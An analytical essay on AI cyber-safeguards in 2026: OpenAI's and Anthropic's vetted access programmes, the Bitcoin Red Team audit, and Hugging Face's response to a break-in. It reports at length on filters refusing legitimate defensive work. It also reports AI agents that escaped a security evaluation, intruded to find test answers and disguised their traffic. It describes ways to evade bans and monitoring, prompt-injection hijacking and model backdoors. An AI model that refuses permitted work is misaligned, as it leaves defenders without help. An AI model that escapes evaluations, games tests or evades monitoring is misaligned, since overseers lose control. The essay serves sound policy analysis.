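Suppose an AI company uses both confidential computing and anonymous credentials, so it can't read the text and doesn't know users' names. It serves 5,000 vetted researchers who each run 100 sessions a month, and its classifier wrongly flags one session in a thousand. That produces 500 false alarms a month. If a few attackers in the group cause another 20 alarms, about 96% of all alarms are false, and every alarm may carry the same label, "intrusion, high". The company can't suspend everyone who triggers an alarm, and without reading the text it can't tell which 20 came from attackers.

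An honest researcher could appeal with their own copy of the conversation. OpenGradient's protected machine signs every response together with its request, so a user could prove that they hadn't edited either. That would address the worry about forged evidence when customers keep the logs. But a dishonest user could still send only the harmless conversations, unless the machine also numbered them so that missing ones could be detected. A researcher might also have to reveal a client's name to explain what they were doing. The association could hear the appeal instead of the AI company, since it already knows who the researcher is. It would need to tell the company only whether the alarm was false.

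There is a more basic conflict between anonymity and detecting attacks spread over many sessions. Single-use tokens are designed to prevent requests from being linked, so a company that adopted them would lose the evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI say they need most. A fixed pseudonym for each user would avoid this, because the protected machine could keep an encrypted history under each pseudonym. But a researcher would then build up a long record under one pseudonym, and a single prompt containing their name would connect the whole record to them.

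Investigating a real attack is also difficult. The AI company might need to warn a victim, but a category and a severity don't identify one. OpenAI, in *Our commitment to zero data retention*, invites customers to share content to help investigate verified abuse. A bank whose API key was stolen will probably do so, but an attacker won't. The protected machine could instead save flagged text encrypted under a key split between the AI company and the association, so that neither could read it alone. This would bring back retention, though only of flagged text, and a court could order both to hand over their parts of the key.

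How well bans work would depend mostly on the associations. If five associations each vet the same person, that person has five pseudonyms and can survive four bans. An association that replaces a lost credential has to restore the old pseudonym, or a banned member could get a new one by reporting the credential lost. Members can also lend or sell credentials, much as people already sell verified accounts. Bans would still be no easier to evade than with accounts that require only an email address, but they would be easier to evade than if the AI company checked passports itself.

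### What exists in December 2026

Several parts of this are already in use. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Google and Meta as running confidential systems for their own AI features, but notes that users still have to trust the hardware makers, network operators and abuse monitoring. Apple's system, which it described in 2024, also authorises requests with blind signatures and sends them through a relay, so it hides both the text and the user. However, its credential doesn't certify anything like a professional check.

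Blind tokens are also common on the web. Cryptographers and the internet company Cloudflare developed Privacy Pass in the late 2010s so that people using anonymity tools wouldn't have to keep proving they were human. It became an internet standard in 2024. The search engine Kagi uses it to let paying subscribers search without having their searches linked to their accounts.

| Component | Status |
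|---|---|
| Confidential computing for AI features and smaller AI hosts | Deployed |
| Blind tokens for websites and search | Deployed |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Pilot with a small group of customers |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Early customers testing |
| Anonymous API payment with deposits | Proposed |
| A professional body's anonymous credential for sensitive AI work | Proposed |

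For the last of these, the cryptography is easier than getting the institutions to take part. An association would have to vet researchers and handle appeals, and an AI company would have to give its least restricted models to people whose names it doesn't know. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have offered this. For now, an independent researcher who wants such access has to give the company their name.

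## Vetted access for security researchers and the Bitcoin audit of August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted-access programmes for security researchers whose honest work the filters block. If researchers turned these programmes down because of the identity checks or logging, that would be good evidence that monitoring drives people away. In August 2026, a group of Bitcoin developers used both Chinese open-weight models and restricted American models in the same campaign. Their public account gives more detail than usual on why they switched.

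### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check. In April it added higher tiers for people willing to do more to show that they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals verify their own identity, while companies request access for a team. Companies use the application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, to provide details of the organisation, name a contact person and explain how they plan to use the models. OpenAI can request more information before or after granting access.

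SecurityBrief US reported in April that approved users get versions of existing models that interrupt less often during work such as defensive coding. The highest tiers could also use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained for defensive work. TestingCatalog explains that it supports binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code, as analysts need to do when they study malware. The software developer Simon Willison found OpenAI's announcement hard to follow. He pointed out that the best tools still required a separate application, which didn't seem very different to him from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for selected organisations.

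The legal terms could deter a small firm from accepting vetted access. Under OpenAI's addendum, a customer whose approved access is used in breach of the terms must cover any resulting damages and legal costs that OpenAI owes to a third party, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. A large security company can probably insure against this, but a single stolen login could ruin a two-person consultancy. A consultant who turned down access for this reason would be avoiding legal risk, which has little to do with privacy.

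OpenAI said in April that it was expanding its vetted access programme from a limited pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. These figures are the programme's intended size, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people applied or were rejected. The US government has also influenced who gets access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had led to the June order against Anthropic.

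### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In July 2026 Anthropic's equivalent programme was free, covered the Opus and Sonnet models, and had one level of access. On 6 October Anthropic replaced this with three tiers and added its Mythos models to all of them.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
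| Work it permits | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Main proof | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also a testing record, such as an accreditation or a redacted client report | Also authority to test such systems |
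| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Individuals go through Anthropic's usual identity check. Organisations also have to confirm that they meet certain security standards. Defense Access, for example, requires multi-factor authentication and API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it won't allow API keys at all. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for three weeks. A seven-day limit would have ended their access sooner, unless they could also steal the replacement key.

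Anthropic and the US government together review every organisation for Specialized Access. Members of Project Glasswing moved into this tier without new approval for current models. Anthropic lists reasons it might reject an organisation, including the risk that somebody could compel it to share its access and the risk that it mainly serves military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Anthropic could therefore reject an honest security firm because of the country it works in.

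Researchers who pass the check can still have requests refused. Extortion and denial-of-service attacks are prohibited in every tier, and Anthropic warns that its filters may also block work that a tier allows. In an email published by Fintable (2026), Anthropic's safeguards team explains that ransomware development stays blocked whatever a person's status, and offers a form for reporting mistaken blocks.

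Anthropic doesn't state how many organisations or people it has admitted. One member, a security vendor, announced in *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that it was publishing the first public map of how the industry uses the programme. If so, outsiders had no overview of its use before then.

### Who has to accept logging

By default, participants in Anthropic's programme must accept data retention. To join in July, customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had to set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. Now an organisation with an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the programme under ZDR for internal work. Eligible organisations will also be able to use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards once it is generally available.

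Large companies are the most likely to get an exemption. A volunteer who maintains a widely used library may handle flaws as sensitive as a bank's, and can apply for Defense Access with a personal subscription, but has no comparable way to avoid storage. OpenAI's general terms also let the company withdraw ZDR.

Freelance penetration testers have a more basic problem with Anthropic's programme, because individuals can get only Defense Access and penetration testing falls under Red Team Access. A small testing firm can apply for Red Team Access if, among other things, it has been registered for at least a year and has two certified testers. It can skip those requirements if it has certain credentials, such as a recent credit in its own name in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Client work needs a separate approval, signed off by a company officer. A tester who has just started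 a one-person business will probably not qualify, even if they are willing to show a passport and accept logging.

Anthropic can approve researchers with a public record quickly. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours, before the three tiers existed. The newsletter's impression from the early members was that Anthropic looked for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as conference talks or published vulnerabilities. Many Bitcoin developers work under pseudonyms. Their records may be just as good, but they can use those records only by connecting them to their legal names.

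### The Coldcard thefts and the audit

On 30 July 2026, thieves began exploiting a flaw in Coldcard, a hardware wallet (a small device that holds the secret keys to a person's bitcoin). Some Coldcards had generated their keys with too little randomness, which made the keys easier to guess. The thieves took well over $100 million, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Chinese AI Beats Restricted OpenAI and Anthropic Cybersecurity Models, Bitcoin Industry Warns*.

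In response, volunteers calling themselves the Bitcoin Red Team started using AI to search the rest of Bitcoin's open-source software for flaws. Their leaders were Rob Hamilton, chief executive of AnchorWatch, which insures bitcoin that customers hold themselves, and a developer known only as calle, who created the digital-cash protocol Cashu. InternetUA's *ШІ знайшов майже 5000 вразливостей у проєктах Bitcoin* (2026) reported that about 91% of the early findings came from an automated scanning system, although people still steered the agents and checked results.

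According to calle's *Bitcoin Red Team Update*, 25 developers had worked for 108 hours and scanned 501 projects. They had 7,958 findings and rated 1,280 of them high or critical. The computing bill had just passed $58,000, about $116 per project, and most of it was paid by donors and OpenSats, a nonprofit that funds Bitcoin development. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, accounted for 74% of the spending, and use of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 was rising.

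### How many findings were confirmed

The team doesn't appear to have published a count of confirmed vulnerabilities. A "finding" is a report, usually generated by a model, that some code is faulty, and model-generated reports are often wrong.

About 1,970 of the findings (24.7%) came with a reproducible proof of concept, meaning code or steps that trigger the fault, up from about 21% in the first report. This is the best available figure, but the team ran the tests itself, and a proof of concept can demonstrate a real bug that no attacker could profit from. Some findings without a proof of concept may also be real.

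The developers who maintain the software are better judges of whether a flaw matters, but most hadn't yet been told about the flaws in theirs. By 8 August the team had reported 29.4% of its findings, or about 2,340, so maintainers can't have confirmed more than that in response to its reports. At the time of the first report, the team had notified only 19 projects. On 6 August, calle (2026) wrote in *Bitcoin Red Team update* that outreach was the biggest bottleneck. Only 19.5% of the projects had a file explaining how to report a security problem, and 13.1% listed an email address in it. Bitcoin Magazine later wrote that maintainers had validated "many" of the high and critical reports, without giving a number.

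Other AI-assisted audits have published more of these steps.

| | Bitcoin Red Team, 8 August | Anthropic, 2 November | Trail of Bits | Audit of Rust software, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 7,958 | 37,966 | – | – |
| Confirmed, and by whom | About 1,970 reproduced by the team | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed | – | 63 reproduced |
| Reported to maintainers | About 2,340 | 5,087 | 2,036 | 71 |
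| Fixed | – | 629 | 466 | 33 |

In Anthropic (2026), outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidate findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about one in six, and those may have been the most promising. It would therefore be a mistake to apply that rate to the Bitcoin findings. Maintainers had merged fixes for 23% of the reports from the security firm Trail of Bits. The Rust audit announcement on Openwall (2026) argues that every candidate should be reproduced before anyone reports it, because unreproduced findings are where most such work "turns into noise".

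By that standard, about three-quarters of the Bitcoin findings were still unproven on 8 August. But the team tried to reproduce critical findings on local test networks before reporting them, so the reports that maintainers received were probably better than the full list. The growing share of findings with a proof of concept is better evidence that accuracy was improving than the rising share rated high or critical, which calle cited. A scanner that exaggerates severity would also produce more high and critical findings, though the team said it had tightened its ratings.

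The audit was useful even if most of its findings turn out to be wrong. If only a tenth of the findings rated high or critical were real, the volunteers would have found 128 serious flaws for about $450 each, not counting their time.

### Blocked after passing the check

Hamilton had completed OpenAI's identity check months before the audit. He then joined its trusted-access programme and went back to code with a problem he had already reported privately to the developers. According to Bitcoin Magazine, OpenAI blocked him from analysing it further. Hamilton wrote that it "absolutely guts me as a patriotic American", but that he would go back to Chinese open-source models. Days later he got access to Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI model for cybersecurity work. OpenAI blocked him again within 19 minutes, while he was testing Bitcoin infrastructure for weaknesses.

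Neither Hamilton's prompts nor OpenAI's explanation is public, so outsiders can't tell whether either block was reasonable. OpenAI has argued that access should depend on who is using a model, how they use it and what other signs of trust it has. But by Hamilton's account, its systems blocked him twice even though it had vetted him and knew who he was.

Others described similar trouble. Francis Pouliot, founder of the exchange Bull Bitcoin, said a Chinese model found a way to steal money through a project he was auditing, demonstrated it on a test network and helped him fix it. The American models he pays for then refused to review the fix. Reviewing a fix is about as defensive as security work gets, but a fix also shows where the hole was, and attackers study fixes to attack people who haven't installed them yet. The platform Hugging Face had also run into refusals while dealing with a break-in.

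Bitcoin Magazine claims in its headline that Chinese AI beats the restricted American models, but it mostly compares a model that did the work with one that refused, which is weak evidence of which is better at finding flaws. PortlandHODL, a Bitcoin Core contributor who builds software for Hamilton's company, joked that an American model had answered "You're absolutely right!" where a Chinese one had found 78 critical vulnerabilities, but he did not indicate how many were genuine. By 8 August the team had started using OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber models, and calle wrote that they were producing "incredible results". The volunteers' main problem with these models seems to have been getting them to do the work.

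### The open letter of 10 August

On 10 August the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, published an open letter to AI companies. More than 70 organisations signed it, including exchanges, mining firms, companies that hold bitcoin for others, and open-source groups. The signatories asked for clear trusted-access programmes for qualified defenders, early access to models with strong cyber abilities, and enough computing power to use them. They also asked for secure environments for reviewing code and direct contact with the AI companies' security teams. They argued that current restrictions left defenders with weaker open-weight models while sophisticated attackers faced no such limits.

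According to Bitcoin Magazine, the letter asked for vetting, not for less logging or an end to identity checks. PortlandHODL wanted access programmes for US citizens doing defensive work. These would require more identification than OpenAI's or Anthropic's current checks, neither of which reliably establishes citizenship. Bitcoin developers tend to care about privacy more than most people, yet their public complaints were about refusals.

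Neither company appears to have answered the letter in public. The Red Team already had some access to both companies' cyber models two days before the letter came out. Anthropic's October changes met part of the letter's request by letting individual maintainers and bug-bounty hunters apply for Defense Access, which includes the Mythos models. The letter may have had no effect, since Anthropic doesn't mention it on its programme page and many other customers were asking for fewer refusals.

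The new tiers would still have been an awkward fit for the Red Team. Its members could have applied individually, and Defense Access covers independent research that ends in a private report to the developers. But exploit development falls under Red Team Access, which is only for organisations. A volunteer who reproduces a theft on a test network writes an exploit to check that a vulnerability is real. An applicant can't tell from the tier descriptions whether that counts as independent research or exploit development.

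### Why the companies keep blocking vetted users

The companies justify their restrictions by arguing that attacks and defensive security work look alike. OpenAI writes in its application form that it doesn't expect extra identity checks to prevent all misuse, only to reduce the risk when combined with its other safeguards. Keeping a filter on after vetting would be consistent with this, because an approved user may be dishonest or may have lost control of their account.

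Bitcoin is a particularly difficult case because a working wallet exploit can be used to steal money, and the victim can't ask a bank to reverse the payment. The volunteers' experience also supports some caution. According to calle, turning a simple memory flaw into a complete attack used to take a highly skilled hacker, but "today, that's a single prompt".

Hamilton replied that honest researchers would run into these blocks but criminals wouldn't. This is too strong, since a criminal using the same OpenAI model would meet the same filter. But criminals can also use Kimi K3, so a block protects the public only from attacks that an American model could help with and Kimi couldn't. The dispute therefore depends largely on how far behind the open-weight models are. If they are well behind, as the letter suggests, the blocks hold back attackers but also deprive defenders of something valuable.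 If Kimi is about as good, the blocks do little to stop attackers, and defenders lose little by switching to it. The critics complained that August both that the blocks didn't stop attackers and that they deprived defenders of something valuable, and it is hard for both complaints to be entirely right.

### What wider vetting would cost

Staff time probably isn't the main obstacle to vetting more people. If 20,000 researchers applied and each application took two hours to review, the work would take 40,000 hours, or about 22 people working full-time for a year, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

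Delay is a bigger problem in an emergency. The Red Team scanned its 501 projects in four and a half days. If Anthropic had met its two-day target, it would have approved an application for Defense Access in time to help, but an application for Red Team Access would have taken longer than the scan.

Reviewers would also make mistakes. If 1% of those 20,000 applicants were criminals and the reviewers caught 95% of them, ten would still get access to the models with the weakest filters. Anthropic says it already requires data retention in the programme to monitor misuse and detect bad actors. The more people a company admits, the more it will want to keep records of what they do. Researchers who ask for fewer refusals may therefore face more logging. The Bitcoin volunteers seemed willing to accept this, but others might not.

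Organisations that already know the researchers could do some of the vetting. OpenSats reimburses the AI costs of people who look for flaws in Bitcoin software, and its fund was still receiving donations in late November (OpenSats, 2026). On its application form, *RED Token Reimbursement*, OpenSats asks people who they are and what they have worked on, and warns them not to include any details of unreported vulnerabilities. An AI company could accept a recommendation from such an organisation as one piece of evidence, but it would then depend on the judgement of a group that has no experience of catching people who misuse AI and might be reluctant to reject members of its own community.

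### Why the Bitcoin volunteers used Chinese models

Hamilton's case is fairly good evidence that refusals drive researchers to open-weight models, but weak evidence that privacy concerns do. He had already passed OpenAI's identity check, so dropping it wouldn't have kept him as a user. Deleting his prompts wouldn't have kept him either, because the filter would still have blocked him.

Price may also have mattered. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber put the cost of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, at about one-sixth that of leading closed models. If the same ratio held for Kimi K3, the work the team did with it for roughly $43,000 would have cost about $258,000 with leading closed models, which is a lot for a campaign funded by donations. Some volunteers might have chosen Kimi even if the American models had never refused. But the team added American models once it could get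 them, so price wasn't the only consideration.

According to the newsletter, GLM-5.2 also appeals to users because they can run it themselves and no government order can turn it off. Protection from such orders mattered more after the June order against Anthropic. Mani Sundaram, an executive at the cloud company Akamai, argues that defenders can't wait for closed platforms to give them permission to act. Akamai rents out the computing power to run open models, so it benefits if customers agree. Sundaram's complaint is about needing permission, so it would apply even to a closed model that logged nothing.

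The volunteers may still have been monitored. calle described adding more "inference sources" as the spending grew, which suggests that the team bought much of its access from companies that host models. Those companies could read the prompts, and some may have checked them for misuse. The Dragos test showed that such services also carried risks. Nothing indicates that the Red Team used any of the three providers that intruders breached, but it was sending unreported flaws in wallet software to somebody else's servers. If the group had cared most about who could read its prompts, it would probably have put more effort into running the models itself.

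### Researchers who never applied

There appears to be no published case of an eligible researcher declining to join either programme because of the logging or the identity check. The closest evidence is Rapid7's rule against sending customer details to cloud-hosted models, but that rule is older than both programmes, so it doesn't show that their terms deterred anyone.

There doesn't seem to be a survey on the question either. CREST's survey of security firms doesn't show why some didn't use AI in penetration testing or whether any had turned down vetted access.

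This lack of evidence shouldn't count for much. People who get blocked have a specific incident to complain about, often with a screenshot, while those who read the terms and close the page usually leave no trace. People who avoid giving their name to an AI company are also less likely than most to explain their decision in public. The public record will therefore overstate the importance of refusals relative to privacy, though nobody knows by how much.

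Anthropic could probably measure this. Its applicants verify their identity, describe their work and accept the programme's terms, including retention, before they submit. If many people stopped at the identity check, that would suggest they objected to being identified, although some would have lacked a suitable document. If many passed the check but stopped at the terms, logging would be a more likely reason. These figures would exclude anyone who read the requirements and never opened the form, so someone would still need to survey researchers outside the programme, and could ask them separately whether they would apply if Anthropic dropped the identity check, stopped storing prompts, or guaranteed fewer blocks.

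## Hugging Face's switch to a Chinese open-weight model during a break-in

The Bitcoin volunteers seem to have bought much of their access to Chinese models from companies that could read their prompts. About three weeks earlier, defenders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had run a Chinese model on their own infrastructure, where no outside AI company could see the work. They were responding to a July 2026 break-in, in which an AI agent got into the company's production systems and collected credentials. OpenAI later found that the attackers were its own agents, which had escaped from a security evaluation and were looking for the answers to the test.

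### Reading 17,000 attacker actions

Hugging Face's responders used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. They needed to establish a timeline, find out which credentials the intruder had touched, and identify which actions were decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis took hours, while such work would usually take days.

The team first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. It then used its own infrastructure to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released a month earlier.

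Hugging Face first named the blocked models in its technical report of 27 July. They were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, adds that the filters treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one.

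The refusals came at a bad time because the intruder had split, compressed and encrypted much of its traffic to disguise it. By noze's account, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets in them, and the team found the rest after reproducing the intruder's key. GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of the hidden payloads, according to the summary reposted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). A team that stopped at the plain search could have left stolen passwords working unless it replaced all its credentials.

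### Refusals first, privacy second

Hugging Face switched because hosted models refused its requests. It called keeping the attack data and credentials in-house "a second benefit". Privacy does seem to have been secondary, because the company tried hosted models first and so was willing to show an AI company at least some of the material. It would probably have kept using hosted models if their filters had not blocked the work.

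The other motives don't fit this case. Fable had been available again worldwide since 1 July, so Hugging Face hadn't lost legal access, and its disclosure doesn't mention price.

Using GLM-5.2 still had a privacy benefit, since a copy of the log on another company's servers would have been another place to steal credentials from. But the benefit was partial, because the blocked requests had already gone to the providers, and Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years. Hugging Face's statement that no attacker data left its environment can therefore be true only of the work it did with GLM-5.2.

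Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also made a complaint more closely related to monitoring. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that responders can't risk "getting your account flagged" during an incident. A suspension halfway through an investigation would be worse than a refusal, but Hugging Face hasn't said that any provider flagged its account.

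Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. Delangue went further on X, calling for all defenders to have more powerful models "without restrictions", as quoted in Aaj News' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). His business depends on open models, so the company's more cautious statement is better evidence of what the responders concluded.

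### A block that Anthropic's own policy didn't intend

Earlier in July, Anthropic had published a list of what Fable 5's cyber filter should and shouldn't stop. It listed log analysis, incident response and reverse-engineering malware as benign uses. Anthropic says any blocks on these uses are probably false positives, caused by a "safety margin" that it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. By that standard, the filter should not have blocked Hugging Face.

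This can happen because the same policy prohibits malware development and the channels attackers use to control compromised machines, and a responder's log is full of both. When the prompt contains thousands of real attack commands, the responder's explanation may have little effect.

Other defenders had similar trouble. In June, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine incident-response and forensic tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, describes another case in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). His team asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of OpenWorker, its own open-source agent. One stopped early and the other tried to pass the job to a weaker model. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

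Refusals also drove Ng's switch to Chinese models. He was promoting OpenWorker and used it to run those models, but the code was already public, so he can't have had much motive to hide it from an AI company.

### How far behind GLM-5.2 was

Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 before any government had published a test of it. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released its findings on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, and probably the best of any open-weight model when GLM-5.2 was released.

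GLM-5.2 was still well behind newer American models. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards taking control. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview 57%. CAISI turned off the American models' outer filters for these tests, so an ordinary customer couldn't have used all of that ability.

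The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer of these networks. It also warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

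These tests mostly measure attacking, whereas Hugging Face needed to read logs and decode messages. Aspen Digital cites evaluations by two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, that are closer to that work. In them, GLM-5.2 did well compared with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on security investigation and finding vulnerabilities, at half the cost.

The lag probably matters less to someone responding to a break-in than to someone searching for new flaws. Hugging Face's intruder had left the evidence in the logs, and a model at February's level was good enough to decode most of it. Finding a subtle flaw in software that experts have already checked is harder, so a defender who switches to an open-weight model for that work is more likely to miss something.

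Kimi K3 somewhat narrowed the capability gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American models. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, too late for Hugging Face's first analysis. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It did not take full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

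### What the work costs

AISI also compared costs, pairing each open-weight model with an older closed model of roughly similar ability.

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |
| One long attack on a simulated network | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
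| One long attack on a simulated network | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |

A defender could run DeepSeek's model dozens of times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5. But on the simulated network shown in AISI's report, DeepSeek's model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an older and less capable Claude model, so the cheaper run in the last row also achieves less.

AISI used the prices that each developer advertises for its own API. A company that runs the model itself pays for hardware instead, even when the hardware is idle. At an assumed rent of $30 an hour, a suitable server would cost $21,600 for a 30-day month. The company would have to run about 1,400 short tasks a month before renting became cheaper than paying Opus 4.6's price for each one. For a four-day emergency, though, the rent would be only $2,880, very little compared with the cost of a serious break-in.

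### Hardware and upkeep

GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At one byte each, the parameters take up about 753 gigabytes of memory. Hugging Face reportedly used a compressed version from Nvidia that stores most of them in half a byte each, which reduces the total to roughly 380 gigabytes, plus working space for the text. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1,130 gigabytes, so either version fits on one machine. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, and even at half a byte each it would need about 1,400 gigabytes, more than that server has.

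CAISI ran the one-byte version on rented cloud servers and checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. CAISI's results don't directly cover the smaller version that Hugging Face used, which may be slightly worse.

Few companies have as much hardware and expertise as Hugging Face. One reader commenting on its disclosure asked whether a much smaller Qwen model would be enough for a company without that hardware. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers, but gave no figures for speed. A company that rents a server in an emergency must trust the cloud provider with its logs, though no AI company sees them.

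Self-hosting also means doing without a vendor's help. The Nvidia version comes under the MIT licence, which lets almost anyone use the model but gives no warranty (NVIDIA, 2026). Z.ai doesn't have to help if the model fails. The security company F5 Labs says the user also becomes responsible for patching, auditing logs and protecting the server. This work can be urgent. In November, an intruder broke into NEAR AI through a flaw in the software that ran its models.

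In return, nobody can withdraw the model or change it without warning. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test one before an incident. That seems sensible, because setting up a server of this size during a break-in could take a long time.

### Security risks in the model

A downloaded model can be dangerous even before it answers a question. F5 Labs warns that many models come in a file format called Pickle, which can run hidden code when someone opens the file, while safer formats such as Safetensors hold only data. The loading software can also have flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers GLM4 Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) describes one in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let a malicious file for GLM4, an earlier model, run an attacker's code. Checking where a file came from and opening it first on an isolated machine remove much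 of this risk.

Deliberate backdoors are harder to rule out. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then, for example, overlook certain malware. Cutting the model's network connection wouldn't prevent this. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors but argues against judging models by country alone. Neither CAISI nor AISI reports finding a backdoor in GLM-5.2, though their tests weren't designed to look for one.

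The most relevant risk for log analysis is hijacking, in which the model follows instructions contained in the text it reads. An intruder who expects an AI to read the logs could plant an instruction to ignore certain files. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

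F5 Labs rated GLM-5.2 less favourably, scoring it 46.58 in July on its index of resistance to common attacks, compared with 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. The two results may not conflict, because F5's index also counts jailbreaks, and responders analysing a break-in don't need protection from their own jailbreaks. F5 also sells products for securing AI models. But the gap is wide enough that a careful team would give the model read-only access to the logs and check its main findings by hand.

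### What nobody sees any more

An AI company can watch for misuse, update its filters and ban users only because it controls access to the model. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights.

Dishonest users gain the most from being able to run an open-weight model themselves. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved writing exploits. A user who runs the model can also remove its refusal training. DeepSeek V4-Pro was even easier to misuse, since AISI overcame its occasional refusals just by asking again. An attacker who self-hosts has no account to ban and leaves no history for investigators to search.

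Honest users also lose some protection when they host a model themselves. An AI company might notice that someone has stolen a customer's API key, but no outside company monitors a self-hosted model. An intruder who reaches the server can use the model against its owner with no filter to block them. To detect this kind of misuse, the owner has to set up its own logs and alarms, as F5 Labs recommends.

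Hugging Face's switch didn't make it easier for anyone to misuse AI, since the company was investigating a crime and anyone could already download GLM-5.2. The incident is better evidence for monitoring than against it. The intruding agents ran on closed OpenAI models without the usual outer safeguards, though Hugging Face had guessed that the intruder was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but such safeguards are meant to catch activity like this campaign of thousands of hostile actions.

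### How the companies responded

OpenAI (2026) eased its restrictions on Hugging Face only after the break-in was over, when it added the company to its trusted-access programme in July. It also encouraged other defenders to apply. When Reuters asked whether safeguards were hindering security work, OpenAI pointed to its announcement of these steps and Anthropic didn't immediately reply.

Anthropic later loosened its restrictions in several ways. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) describes putting Mythos 5 inside other companies' security products. Users receive a specific result, such as a patch, and can't prompt the model directly. This limits misuse, but a responder facing an unfamiliar encryption scheme may need to ask questions the product's designer didn't anticipate. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits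 for securing open-source software. In September it released Fable 5.1, whose cyber filters interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often per session, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Kelly. The August announcement doesn't mention Hugging Face, and many other customers had complained, so it's unclear how much this case influenced the changes.

### How officials responded

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. His argument leaves out the reason for the filters, which was that the American models could do much more for an attacker.

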